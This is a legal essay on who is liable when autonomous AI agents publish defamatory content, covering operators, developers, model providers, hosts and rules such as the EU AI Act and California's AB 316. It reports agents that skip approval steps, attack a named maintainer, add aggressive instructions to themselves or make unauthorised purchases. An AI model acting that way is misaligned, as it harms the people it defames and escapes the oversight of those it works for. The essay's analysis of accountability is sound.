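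*Moffatt* is the clearest example of system responsibility among the rulings. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a passenger. The tribunal replied that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which it found a "remarkable submission" (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and it had to pay C$650.88 in damages. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation rather than defamation, which, as Lerners sets out, requires the claimant to have relied on the false information and lost something as a result. Hale did not rely on the headline, so he could not bring this claim, but he could still argue that Nair was negligent because she did not take reasonable care.

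The Munich and Kiel rulings are about content, since each ordered a company to stop making particular statements. But both courts attributed the statements to the company because it had chosen to run the software, so responsibility for the content overlaps in practice with responsibility for running the software.

System responsibility alone would leave some victims without a remedy. If Nair had built an excellent approval system and it failed once, she might not be at fault, but the headline would still be false and Hale would still need it taken down. Content responsibility alone could make her pay heavily for an error she had taken every reasonable step to prevent. It also does little to stop search engines, journalists and other AI systems from repeating a claim after its author has withdrawn it, a problem HIIG describes.

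German law offers a sensible compromise by requiring fault for damages but not for an order to stop publishing a statement. Under that rule, a court could order MJ Rathbun's operator to take down any unlawful claims in the post even if the operator had never read it. Shambaugh would have to prove carelessness only if he also wanted damages.

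## Dividing responsibility among operator, developer, model provider and host

Tom Hale could sue Priya Nair over the false headline, but he could also sue whoever wrote the agent software, the company that trained the model, or the company that hosts the blog. Even if they all agreed about what happened that Monday, they could still disagree about who should pay for it.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in an essay on Schneier on Security that whoever deploys an agent should be responsible instead. American law has not settled the question. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that current law would always make somebody liable.

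*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes dividing responsibility among these parties as a problem of "many hands". If courts divide liability according to blame, each party can argue that the agent acted autonomously. Kolt suggests considering how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. These two tests can favour holding different parties responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator could have prevented the attack on Shambaugh by reading one post, but may have little money. A model provider has money, but had no reason to watch that blog.

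| Party | What it controls | What it can foresee | Main legal routes | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, accounts, approval, the off switch | That the agent will eventually write something false about someone | Defamation, negligent supervision, liability like an employer's | Nobody could have foreseen this kind of post |
| Developer of the agent software | Default settings, the approval step | That many operators will keep the defaults | Negligence, defective design | The operator chose or changed the settings |
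| Model provider | Training, testing, filters | That some users will produce defamatory text | Negligence, defective design, failure to warn | The safeguards were reasonable and the operator's instructions caused the harm |
| Host | Whether the post stays up | Very little until somebody complains | Defamation, in countries that allow it | Somebody else wrote the post |

### The operator

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give the fullest argument for holding the people behind an agent responsible. It runs roughly like this:

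1. In much of the law, liability depends on what somebody intended or knew.
2. An AI agent has no intentions in the way a person does.
3. If courts looked for an intention in the agent, they would find none, and people could escape liability by using AI.
4. Courts should therefore apply objective standards, such as whether somebody took reasonable care.
5. The agent is not itself a responsible party, so these standards should apply to the people and organisations that design and use it.

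Ayres and Balkin conclude that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human with an AI. *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974) shows why this matters. A newspaper reporter had knowingly put falsehoods into a feature about a bereaved family. The US Supreme Court held the publisher liable for invading the family's privacy because the reporter wrote the feature as part of his job, even though nobody had shown that the publisher itself knew about the falsehoods. If an AI had written the feature, the court would have had no reporter's knowledge to attribute to the publisher.

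A court could fill that gap by treating what the agent read as the operator's knowledge, much as employers usually count as knowing what their employees learn at work. Nair's agent had read the correct register entry, so the court would treat her as knowing that the headline was false. That seems too harsh, since the newspaper in *Sullivan* escaped liability even though its own files contradicted the advertisement, and requiring reasonable care is better.

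Ayres and Balkin would replace the recklessness test with a reasonableness test for AI programs, which would still be a large change when a public official sues. Nair would owe Hale more care for her agent's work than for a human reporter's. They argue that the recklessness test exists to avoid frightening people into silence, and that software can't be frightened. But the threat of a lawsuit could still frighten Nair, and an American court could hardly adopt their rule for her without departing from *Sullivan*. They would keep ordinary defamation law for a person who prompts a model and then decides to publish the result, but that doesn't describe an operator who leaves both steps to an agent.

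Schneier and Sanders argue that a company, which is liable for its human writers' mistakes, would have a reason to replace them with AI if it could blame the AI for errors instead. They accept that holding companies liable for AI mistakes may make some uses of agents unprofitable. Contract law already works in a similar way. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite lets electronic agents form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed their actions.

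Nair would reply that her agent disobeyed her, but that argument wouldn't help an employer much. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it. The employer still had to pay because the driver was doing his job, though badly. Nair's agent was likewise doing the job she gave it when it skipped the approval step.

Employers usually answer for employees but not for independent contractors, whom they control less closely. Kolt quotes a warning that, if agents are treated the same way, operators could escape liability by failing to control them. On that reasoning, the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would protect MJ Rathbun's operator. Kolt prefers another rule from agency law, which makes people liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising whoever acts for them. He uses agency law as a guide, without claiming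 that it already applies to software.

An operator can be negligent without foreseeing exactly what an agent will write, because a claimant generally has to show only that the type of harm was foreseeable. A restaurant that leaves fish in the sun can be liable even if it can't predict which customer will fall ill. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* makes a related point, that hacking by agents becomes easier to call foreseeable as incidents become more common. Since February 2026, anyone running an agent that submits code has had less excuse for failing to foresee that it might attack a maintainer.

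The objection is stronger for an agent that publishes recipes and one day accuses a neighbour of poisoning his wife. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits such unpredictable systems. Courts could instead compare the agent's post with what a careful human writer would have published, and hold the operator liable if the post falls short. A careful reporter with the register open would not have written that Hale "took" the money. This test would be hard on hobbyists, but they are already liable for what they write themselves.

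### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316, now California's Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed somebody cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out one version of the responsibility gap argument in court.

The bill's practical effect may be small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. Business groups worried that the bill would also keep out evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence defendants could still use.

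A claimant must still prove the whole case, so Hale must prove every element of defamation. Nair could still argue that she did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable, or that the software's developer was partly to blame.

AB 316 probably doesn't bar Nair from arguing "I never read it" either, because that argument is about what Nair knew, not what the AI did by itself. As a public official, Hale has to prove actual malice, and Nair can deny it without mentioning the agent's autonomy.

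### Developers and model providers

Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defectively designed product, because a model doesn't investigate a story as a journalist would. In a design-defect claim, a court weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, often by asking whether a safer design was available. Ayres and Balkin would require designers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, update the system and warn users, though a warning would not excuse a careless design. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its part in producing the system.

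Hale would face several obstacles:

- Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability.
- Product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not reputations.
- There are few agreed standards for judging whether a developer took enough care.
- The provider can say that the same model writes harmless newsletters for thousands of other people.

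Haykel argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can. He would let the law presume a developer liable if its agent departed from published safety methods or industry practice, unless the developer proved that it had reasonable safeguards. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would go further, making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

Who can prevent harm most easily depends on the fault. Nair could have caught this headline in a minute, while a model provider would have had to check whether Hale took the money. But if an approval step fails for one in ten users, the software's developer can repair it once for everyone.

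If the developer had promised Nair that the software would hold every draft, she could bring the developer into the case. The Independent Tribune compares this to a shop that sues a manufacturer after a homeowner sues the shop over a faulty product. Software licences often disclaim liability, which may limit what Nair can recover from the developer, but Hale never agreed to the licence.

Kolt considers holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, as the law does with human specialists. An agent sold for writing news would then have to be better at it than a general assistant. But he worries that the richest developers might avoid making specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money for safety.

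Responsibility is hardest to assign for an open-weight model. Its original developer can't see who is using it, fix every copy or cut anyone off, and a user may have removed the safeguards. AB 316 also covers people who modify AI, so a user who removed the safeguards couldn't argue in defense that the model acted autonomously. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center under which the original developer could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. That seems a reasonable limit for a general-purpose model. A developer who releases one with no safeguards against obvious misuse has a weaker defense than one whose safeguards somebody else removed.

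### Hosts and Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Hale could therefore sue Nair over a post on a blogging platform, but usually could not sue the platform.

Section 230 protects a platform even after someone complains to it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared and he received many abusive calls. The court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the problem.

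The host's protection covers information from another "information content provider", meaning any person or organisation at least partly responsible for creating it. A claimant might argue that nobody created an agent's post, so there is no other provider and the host loses its protection. The host can answer that the operator instructed the agent and is therefore partly responsible for the text. A host that only stores posts from other people's agents is probably protected.

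A host has weaker protection from liability when its own AI helps write the text. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses two rulings by the same judge on the same day in March 2026, both about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck*, the claimants said that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the claimants said only that Meta had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 protected it.

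The judge in *Bouck* also rejected Meta's argument that no human had seen the warning signs because software had reviewed the advertisements. An AI agent's operator could make a similar argument. The judge called Meta's argument "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the judge should have considered more carefully when a machine can "know" something, and whether handing a task to one amounts to wilful blindness. In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* on other grounds, without deciding whether Meta was liable.

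It is still uncertain whether Section 230 protects companies such as OpenAI from claims about what their models write. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported that no court had explicitly extended the protection that far. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not even raised Section 230 in a lawsuit over its chatbots. According to the magazine Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section, thinks a service is immune only if it did not help create the content. His reading seems right, given the wording of the act.

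Hosts may also have to spend more to defend themselves. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a host in the Ninth Circuit can no longer immediately appeal when a judge refuses it Section 230 protection. A small host might remove a post after a complaint rather than risk a long lawsuit. That would help Hale, but also a corrupt councillor who wanted to suppress a true story.

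### Agents that pass work to other agents

Srinivasan, in a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, objects that AB 316 and similar rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. But one company's agent may choose another company's agent while it is working, and that agent may choose a third. Product liability law has rules for component makers, but they assume that somebody chose the components in advance, whereas a combination of agents may exist for a few minutes without any human having chosen it.

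Srinivasan says AB 316 doesn't specify which companies it bars from blaming the AI. The text seems to bar all of them, since it covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Her stronger point is that it doesn't divide liability among them. A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the US hacking law. Techdirt points out that the hard part is working out which person that is.

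Srinivasan would require a log entry each time one agent hands work to another, recording the instructions, the output and the developer. Legislators could then make each company liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would give that developer a strong reason to keep good logs, but it might be unfair if the operator had chosen the other agents or a specialist agent had produced deceptive output.

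### One post and three contributors

Suppose Hale learns that a man called Owen Pike runs the anonymous blog Millbrook Watch. Pike told his agent to "name the crooks" and "never back down". The model provider had found in tests that such instructions made the model turn suspicions into accusations, but released it without a filter. Three days after the false headline appeared, Hale sent the host a copy of the council's register. The host never replied and left the post up for two months.

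A court puts the damage at £20,000. Of the post's 4,000 readers, 1,000 saw it in the first three days, before the complaint, so the court attributes £5,000 of the damage to that period and £15,000 to the time afterwards. It divides the first amount 80:20 between Pike and the provider, and makes the host pay 40% of the second.

| Party | Before the complaint | After the complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
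| Pike | £4,000 | £7,200 | £11,200 (56%) |
| Model provider | £1,000 | £1,800 | £2,800 (14%) |
| Host | £0 | £6,000 | £6,000 (30%) |

These figures are invented, and a real court would be less precise. The provider's share is the least certain, because a court might not accept that the provider owed Hale any duty. But the example shows how much single log entries could matter:

| Log entry | Likely effect on the shares |
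|---|---|
| A message from Pike: "make Hale look corrupt" | Pike pays most or all of the damages |
| The model refused twice before Pike reworded his request | Pike pays more and the provider less |
| Pike used a copy of the model with its safeguards removed | The provider pays little or nothing |
| The agent added "never back down" to its own instructions | Pike looks careless rather than malicious, and may pay less |
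| The host's staff opened the complaint and closed it without replying | The host pays more |
| 3,000 of the 4,000 readers came before the complaint | The host's total falls from £6,000 to £2,000 |

Pike holds several of these records and the host holds the last two, so each has a reason to lose some of them.

The host's liability also depends on the country. In England, a website can lose its defence if it ignores a valid complaint from somebody who can't identify the author, as Hale couldn't when he complained. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the host completely.

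If Pike has no money, the rule for collecting damages may matter more than the percentages. Under joint and several liability, Hale could collect the full £20,000 from any one of the three, and they would then have to divide the cost among themselves. Many US states limit this rule. With each party owing only its own share, Hale would get £2,800 if Pike had no money and Section 230 protected the host.

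### Fault, immunity and compensation funds

Haykel compares three ways of dealing with harm from agents. Liability based on fault gives people a reason to be careful and makes those at fault pay. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and Hale needs somebody to sue.

Another approach gives developers immunity in return for safeguards. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let private organisations certify AI developers, who could use the certificate as a defence in court. Haykel warns that certifiers who depend on developers' fees might compete by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. He also doubts that the science is ready for certification. OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases.

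SB 813 covered personal injury and property damage, so it would probably not have affected Hale. If lawmakers extended immunity to defamation, he would lose a defendant without having agreed to anything. One of Haykel's alternatives avoids this by protecting developers only from claims by their customers, so bystanders like Hale could still sue.

Neither approach helps much if nobody finds the operator. The Berkman Klein proposal compares AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Owners were responsible for their dogs, while people tolerated foxes and hunted wolves, which were dangerous and had no owner. If nobody ever traced an agent like Millbrook Watch's to Pike, it would probably count as a fox, and Hale would have to tolerate it. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) also argues that corporate liability doesn't cover agents without owners.

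A no-fault fund could pay these victims. The US vaccine injury programme has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring claimants to prove fault. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a closer model, since it uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate people hurt by drivers who can't be traced. A levy on model providers could pay for a similar fund, though people who run open-weight models at home would contribute nothing.

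Haykel notes that nobody has enough data on harm from agents to set contributions to a shared fund, and that companies might take less care if the fund paid for their mistakes. The US oil spill fund reduces the second problem by paying victims first and then seeking repayment from whoever was responsible.

A fund for defamation victims would also have to decide whether a post was false with nobody to argue that it was true. People could cheat by having an anonymous agent defame them and then claiming the money, which is much easier than faking a car crash. A more modest fund could pay the legal costs of identifying the operator and getting the post removed, plus a small fixed sum. People would be less tempted to cheat, and removing the post may be worth more to Hale than the money.

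Insurance could help when the operator is known but can't pay. An insurer could offer Pike a lower premium if he approved posts about named people and kept logs outside his control. It would probably refuse to cover lies he had ordered, so it would want to see the logs before paying. But voluntary insurance would mostly attract careful operators, and making it compulsory would require finding the careless ones.

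## Laws and platform rules that require review, records or a named party

Lawsuits and compensation funds deal with harm an agent has already done. Lawmakers and hosts can act earlier by requiring that someone review the agent's text, that the operator keep records, or that a named person answer for what is published. Several such rules exist, but most apply to companies, so they suit Priya Nair's newsletter better than Owen Pike's anonymous blog.

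### Logs and oversight for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains detailed duties on records and oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
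- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets those people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Even under these articles, an agent could publish posts that nobody approved. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it requires them to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be protected against editing by the operator. Someone who discovers a false statement eight months later may find that the operator has lawfully deleted the records.

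The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, a delay of 12 months.

An agent that writes a blog probably won't count as high-risk even then. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The nearest entry covers AI intended to influence an election or how people vote. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. So a general writing agent doesn't become high-risk just because one of its posts loses Tom Hale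 votes.

Pike might take on a provider's duties if he set up his agent to drive Hale out of office, because Article 25 assigns those duties to a person who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. He would then have to produce technical documentation and a risk management system for regulators, which an anonymous blogger is unlikely to do.

HIIG suggests another route, through the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks from general-purpose models. It counts OpenClaw agents among those models, which seems doubtful because OpenClaw is not itself a model. The duties also apply to the companies behind the most powerful models and concern large-scale harm, so one blog's attack on one person would hardly qualify.

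### The exclusion for personal use

Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an activity as professional if it regularly earns money or is part of someone's trade, job or freelance work.

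If Millbrook were in Ireland, Nair would be a deployer because she sells subscriptions. Pike earns nothing from Millbrook Watch and would probably be exempt. A large audience doesn't seem to end the exemption for "purely personal" use, even for a blog about corrupt councillors that the whole town can read. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that an individual makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

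The same court took a stricter view in data protection law. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put information about her colleagues on a home page. The court held that the exemption for personal activities did not cover publication to an unlimited number of people on the internet. Pike might therefore have to tell Hale who is processing Hale's data, even though the AI Act places no duty on Pike. National exemptions for journalism could release him from having to do so.

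MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a "social experiment", but the Act's research exclusion covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which does not describe OpenClaw. The operator would have a better argument under the personal-use exclusion.

### Label the text or review it

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about unreviewed AI text. Since 2 August 2026, a deployer who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

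The headline "Tom Hale took £4,000 from paving firm" would clearly fall under the rule. The Commission's own examples include an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. The rule did not yet apply when the attack on Scott Shambaugh appeared in February, and it is less clear whether it would have covered that post. A dispute over how open-source projects treat AI contributors may be a matter of public interest, but one volunteer's character may not be. An agent that called Hale's neighbour a bad mother would probably need no label, because her parenting is not a matter of public interest. Article 50(4) may therefore give the least protection to the people with the strongest claim to be left alone.

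The Commission defines review strictly. One or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text, and they must at least check its facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that power in practice. These do not count:

- checking only spelling and grammar
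- having an editorial policy
- having another AI system review the text
- approving it after a cursory look

An AI edit made after the review can also cancel the exemption. If Nair had approved the accurate headline and her agent had then shortened it to the false one, her approval would no longer count, because the agent had changed the meaning.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission says the public should be able to easily find contact details for the responsible person, company or "function". A website could apparently meet this by listing an address for "the editor", so Hale would have somewhere to complain but might not learn the editor's name.

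However, Article 50(4) does not require human review. Nair could label every post "AI-generated", read none of them and comply in full. The label would warn readers, but it would not correct the claim about Hale or identify anyone who had checked it. Defamation law would still apply to Nair.

The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If Nair's newsletter took in €40,000 a year, the most she could pay would be €1,200. Hale could complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but none of the fine would go to him.

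### The proof a publisher needs

A publisher can show that it meets Article 50(4) by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act. The Commission and the European AI Board have since recognised the code as an appropriate way to show compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

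Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine for those who do. Publishers who don't sign have to explain their own measures and can expect more requests for information.

A signatory that wants to skip the label must have a policy for reviewing text before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the procedures and staff that make the review adequate. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that established media companies can rely on their existing procedures instead.

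But signatories do not have to document the review of any particular text, even though a policy alone does not count as a review under the guidelines. If Hale complained about an unlabelled headline, Nair could produce a sound policy with her name on it, and the authority still couldn't tell whether she had read the headline. Nor would the headline's being false show that she hadn't, because careful reviewers also miss many errors.

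The outline of staff could expose the worst cases, such as a company that lists a single reviewer for 200 unlabelled posts a day.

So the exemption requires real review, but publishers can prove they qualify mostly with paperwork. Lawmakers could have narrowed this gap by requiring an approval record for each text that names a person. They would have had to weigh that against press freedom, since a regulator who can demand such records can see how editors handled a sensitive story. The code expressly protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, and publishers may choose to keep fuller records.

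### Agents that disclose whom they act for

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission interprets this to mean that agents should also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's examples of systems under the rule include coding agents and bots on social networks.

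This is the closest the EU comes to requiring a named party behind an agent, and it would have helped Shambaugh when MJ Rathbun commented on GitHub. It has several weaknesses:

- The article itself requires disclosure only that the system is an AI. The part about the person behind it appears in the non-binding guidelines.
- It applies to interaction, in which people and the agent can respond to each other. A blog post on its own probably doesn't qualify.
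- The guidelines set no way to check the name, so an agent could claim to act for "millbrookwatch".
- It binds the provider, and an agent that a hobbyist assembles may not have an obvious one.

OpenClaw's developers might be the provider, because the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 50. But the guidelines exempt open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves, and OpenClaw cannot generate text until an operator connects it to a model. Perhaps Pike is the provider of his own agent, because he joined the parts together. The guidelines treat an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as the provider, and the personal-use exclusion covers only deployers' duties. That reading would oddly excuse a hobbyist from the lighter duty to label a post but not from the heavier duty to design a compliant agent, so regulators may well avoid it.

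Hosts that only carry other people's AI text have no duties under these provisions, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to let people report illegal content.

### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill, S. 5051, is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on large online platforms and stop the platforms from excluding competitors' agents.

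The bill includes versions of two of the three measures. Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and keep auditable, real-time records of their agents' actions. The standards agency NIST would identify or write technical standards for verifiable delegation. In the June draft, these standards would cover permissions that a user can limit and revoke, and ways to check that an agent is registered, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the draft would also have required providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

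All this could help identify the person behind a harmful post, since the bill covers user-generated content as well as shopping. But the bill protects the agent's user. The user would get the records, and the bill, as Davis Wright Tremaine summarises it, gives no similar access to the person the agent wrote about. An agent would owe its user loyalty and have to follow the user's directions, so a registered agent would have to obey Pike if he told it to "name the crooks". The bill also has no rule about who pays when an agent goes wrong.

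The bill would probably not apply to Millbrook Watch at all. The June draft defined a large platform as one with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, which a small blogging host won't have. The bill is also written for agents that people get from a company, and Pike runs his own. Even a company that breaks the rules might stay in business, because the June draft let the FTC remove it from the register but not forbid platforms to work with it.

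Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that reliable records of what an agent did and why are not yet technically available. She is right about the "why", because a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its action. A record of the post, the account and the user's instructions is much easier to keep, and would be enough to answer most of Hale's questions. Goodman thinks a legal requirement for records could still work, since it can push companies to develop the technology.

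She also points out that the bill's focus on commerce avoids the most serious First Amendment objections. A law that required approval or a name for every AI-written post about politics would face them.

### State laws

California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using an automated account to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. The law covers private individuals, so it could apply to Pike if Hale were a Californian councillor and the agent posed as a worried resident before an election. Neither this law nor AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense, would require Pike to review the posts, log them or give his name.

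### Guidance from Singapore and China

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends review, records and a named party. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during and after a run.

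The companion report also divides up the work of logging. The agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The deployer protects the logs against tampering and sets up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their records consistent. This would suit a company with a technical team, but Pike would have to do the deployer's part himself. He isn't obliged to, because the principles aren't binding. They also don't make clear whether Hale would be an "authorised party".

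Chinese authorities have gone further on identity. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people can look up who developed an agent and how it is deployed. A national cybersecurity team has recommended full operational logs for OpenClaw. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require ordinary users to declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms there must verify users' real identities, which would make an anonymous operator easier to trace but restricts privacy and free speech in ways many countries would not accept.

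### Hosts' terms

A host's terms of service can bind a hobbyist. GitHub's terms have long barred bots from registering accounts. They allow a "machine account" if a human sets it up, accepts the terms for it, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does.

MJ Rathbun's operator was therefore already responsible under GitHub's rules for the account and for the blog, which GitHub hosted. That responsibility did little to help Shambaugh. GitHub could close the account, but its terms gave him no right to learn who owned it, and a valid email address need not contain a real name. The terms also don't require human approval of posts or a log.

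Wikipedia's rules are stricter. Operators need approval before running a bot that edits articles, and they are responsible for its edits. But these rules apply only on Wikipedia, so an agent that its editors turn away can still write about those editors on a blog, as one did in early 2026.

### Press rules and the AI journalist

The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI agents to report, edit and publish. Ingram, in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, writes that an article on RuntimeWire, a site written almost entirely by agents, was indistinguishable from human work. A person had chosen the subject and given the agent a transcript, but that doesn't show that anyone checked the article.

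In November 2026 the journalist Alberto Puliafito raised the case of "Dr." Aria Bloom, a fictional reporter. Tameez (2026), in *Who answers for an AI journalist?*, quotes his conclusion that Bloom has lost the doctorate and become an "AI Research Agent", but that still "nobody in the room has a name on the door". Readers can now see from the title that Bloom is an AI, which is roughly what Article 50(4) requires for an unreviewed article, but a person Bloom has misdescribed can't learn from it whom to contact. Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, argues that newsrooms need a name people can hold accountable more than a disclosure policy. Ars Technica's quick apology to Shambaugh supports his argument.

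Press codes usually expect editors to check facts and correct errors, but they bind only publications that accept them. Some older media laws apply more widely. In Germany, anyone who runs a website that is not purely personal or family-related must publish a name and address, and a journalistic site must also name a person responsible for its content. France lets non-professional publishers stay anonymous to the public if they give their identity to their host.

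Both rules would cover Pike if he lived there, regardless of who or what wrote his posts, because they apply to the person running the site. The French version would also protect the paving firm's whistleblower better than a public register would. Neither rule does much about an operator who lies. An American version would have to overcome the Supreme Court's protection of anonymous political writing in *McIntyre*.

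### What each rule covers

None of these rules requires a private operator to review a post before an agent publishes it. A hobbyist in the United States who runs an open-weight model at home and publishes through a small host could fall outside every rule in the table, unless the bot deceives Californians to make a sale or influence a vote. A false post about a private person can fall outside Article 50(4) even when a company publishes it.

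| Rule | Human review | Records | Named party | Does it reach Pike's blog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | People must be able to oversee and stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The provider | No, unless he set up the agent to sway an election |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Only to avoid a label | None for individual texts under the code | Only to avoid a label | Probably not, because his use is personal |
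| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), with the guidelines | No | No | Whoever the agent acts for, unverified | Perhaps, when the agent talks to people |
| EU data protection law | No | Enough to show compliance | Whoever controls the data, with exemptions for journalism | Probably |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | No | Yes, for the user | The company providing the agent, and in the June draft its operator | No |
| California's bot law | No | No | No, only disclosure of the bot | Only if it deceives people to win a sale or a vote |
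| Singapore Consensus | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | It binds nobody |
| GitHub's terms | No | No | The account's owner, known to GitHub by email address | Only if GitHub hosts it |
| Press codes | Usually | Varies | Usually | Only if he signs up |
| German media law | No | No | Yes, in public | Yes, if he lives in Germany |
| French media law | No | No | Yes, but the host may be the only one to know | Yes, if he lives in France |
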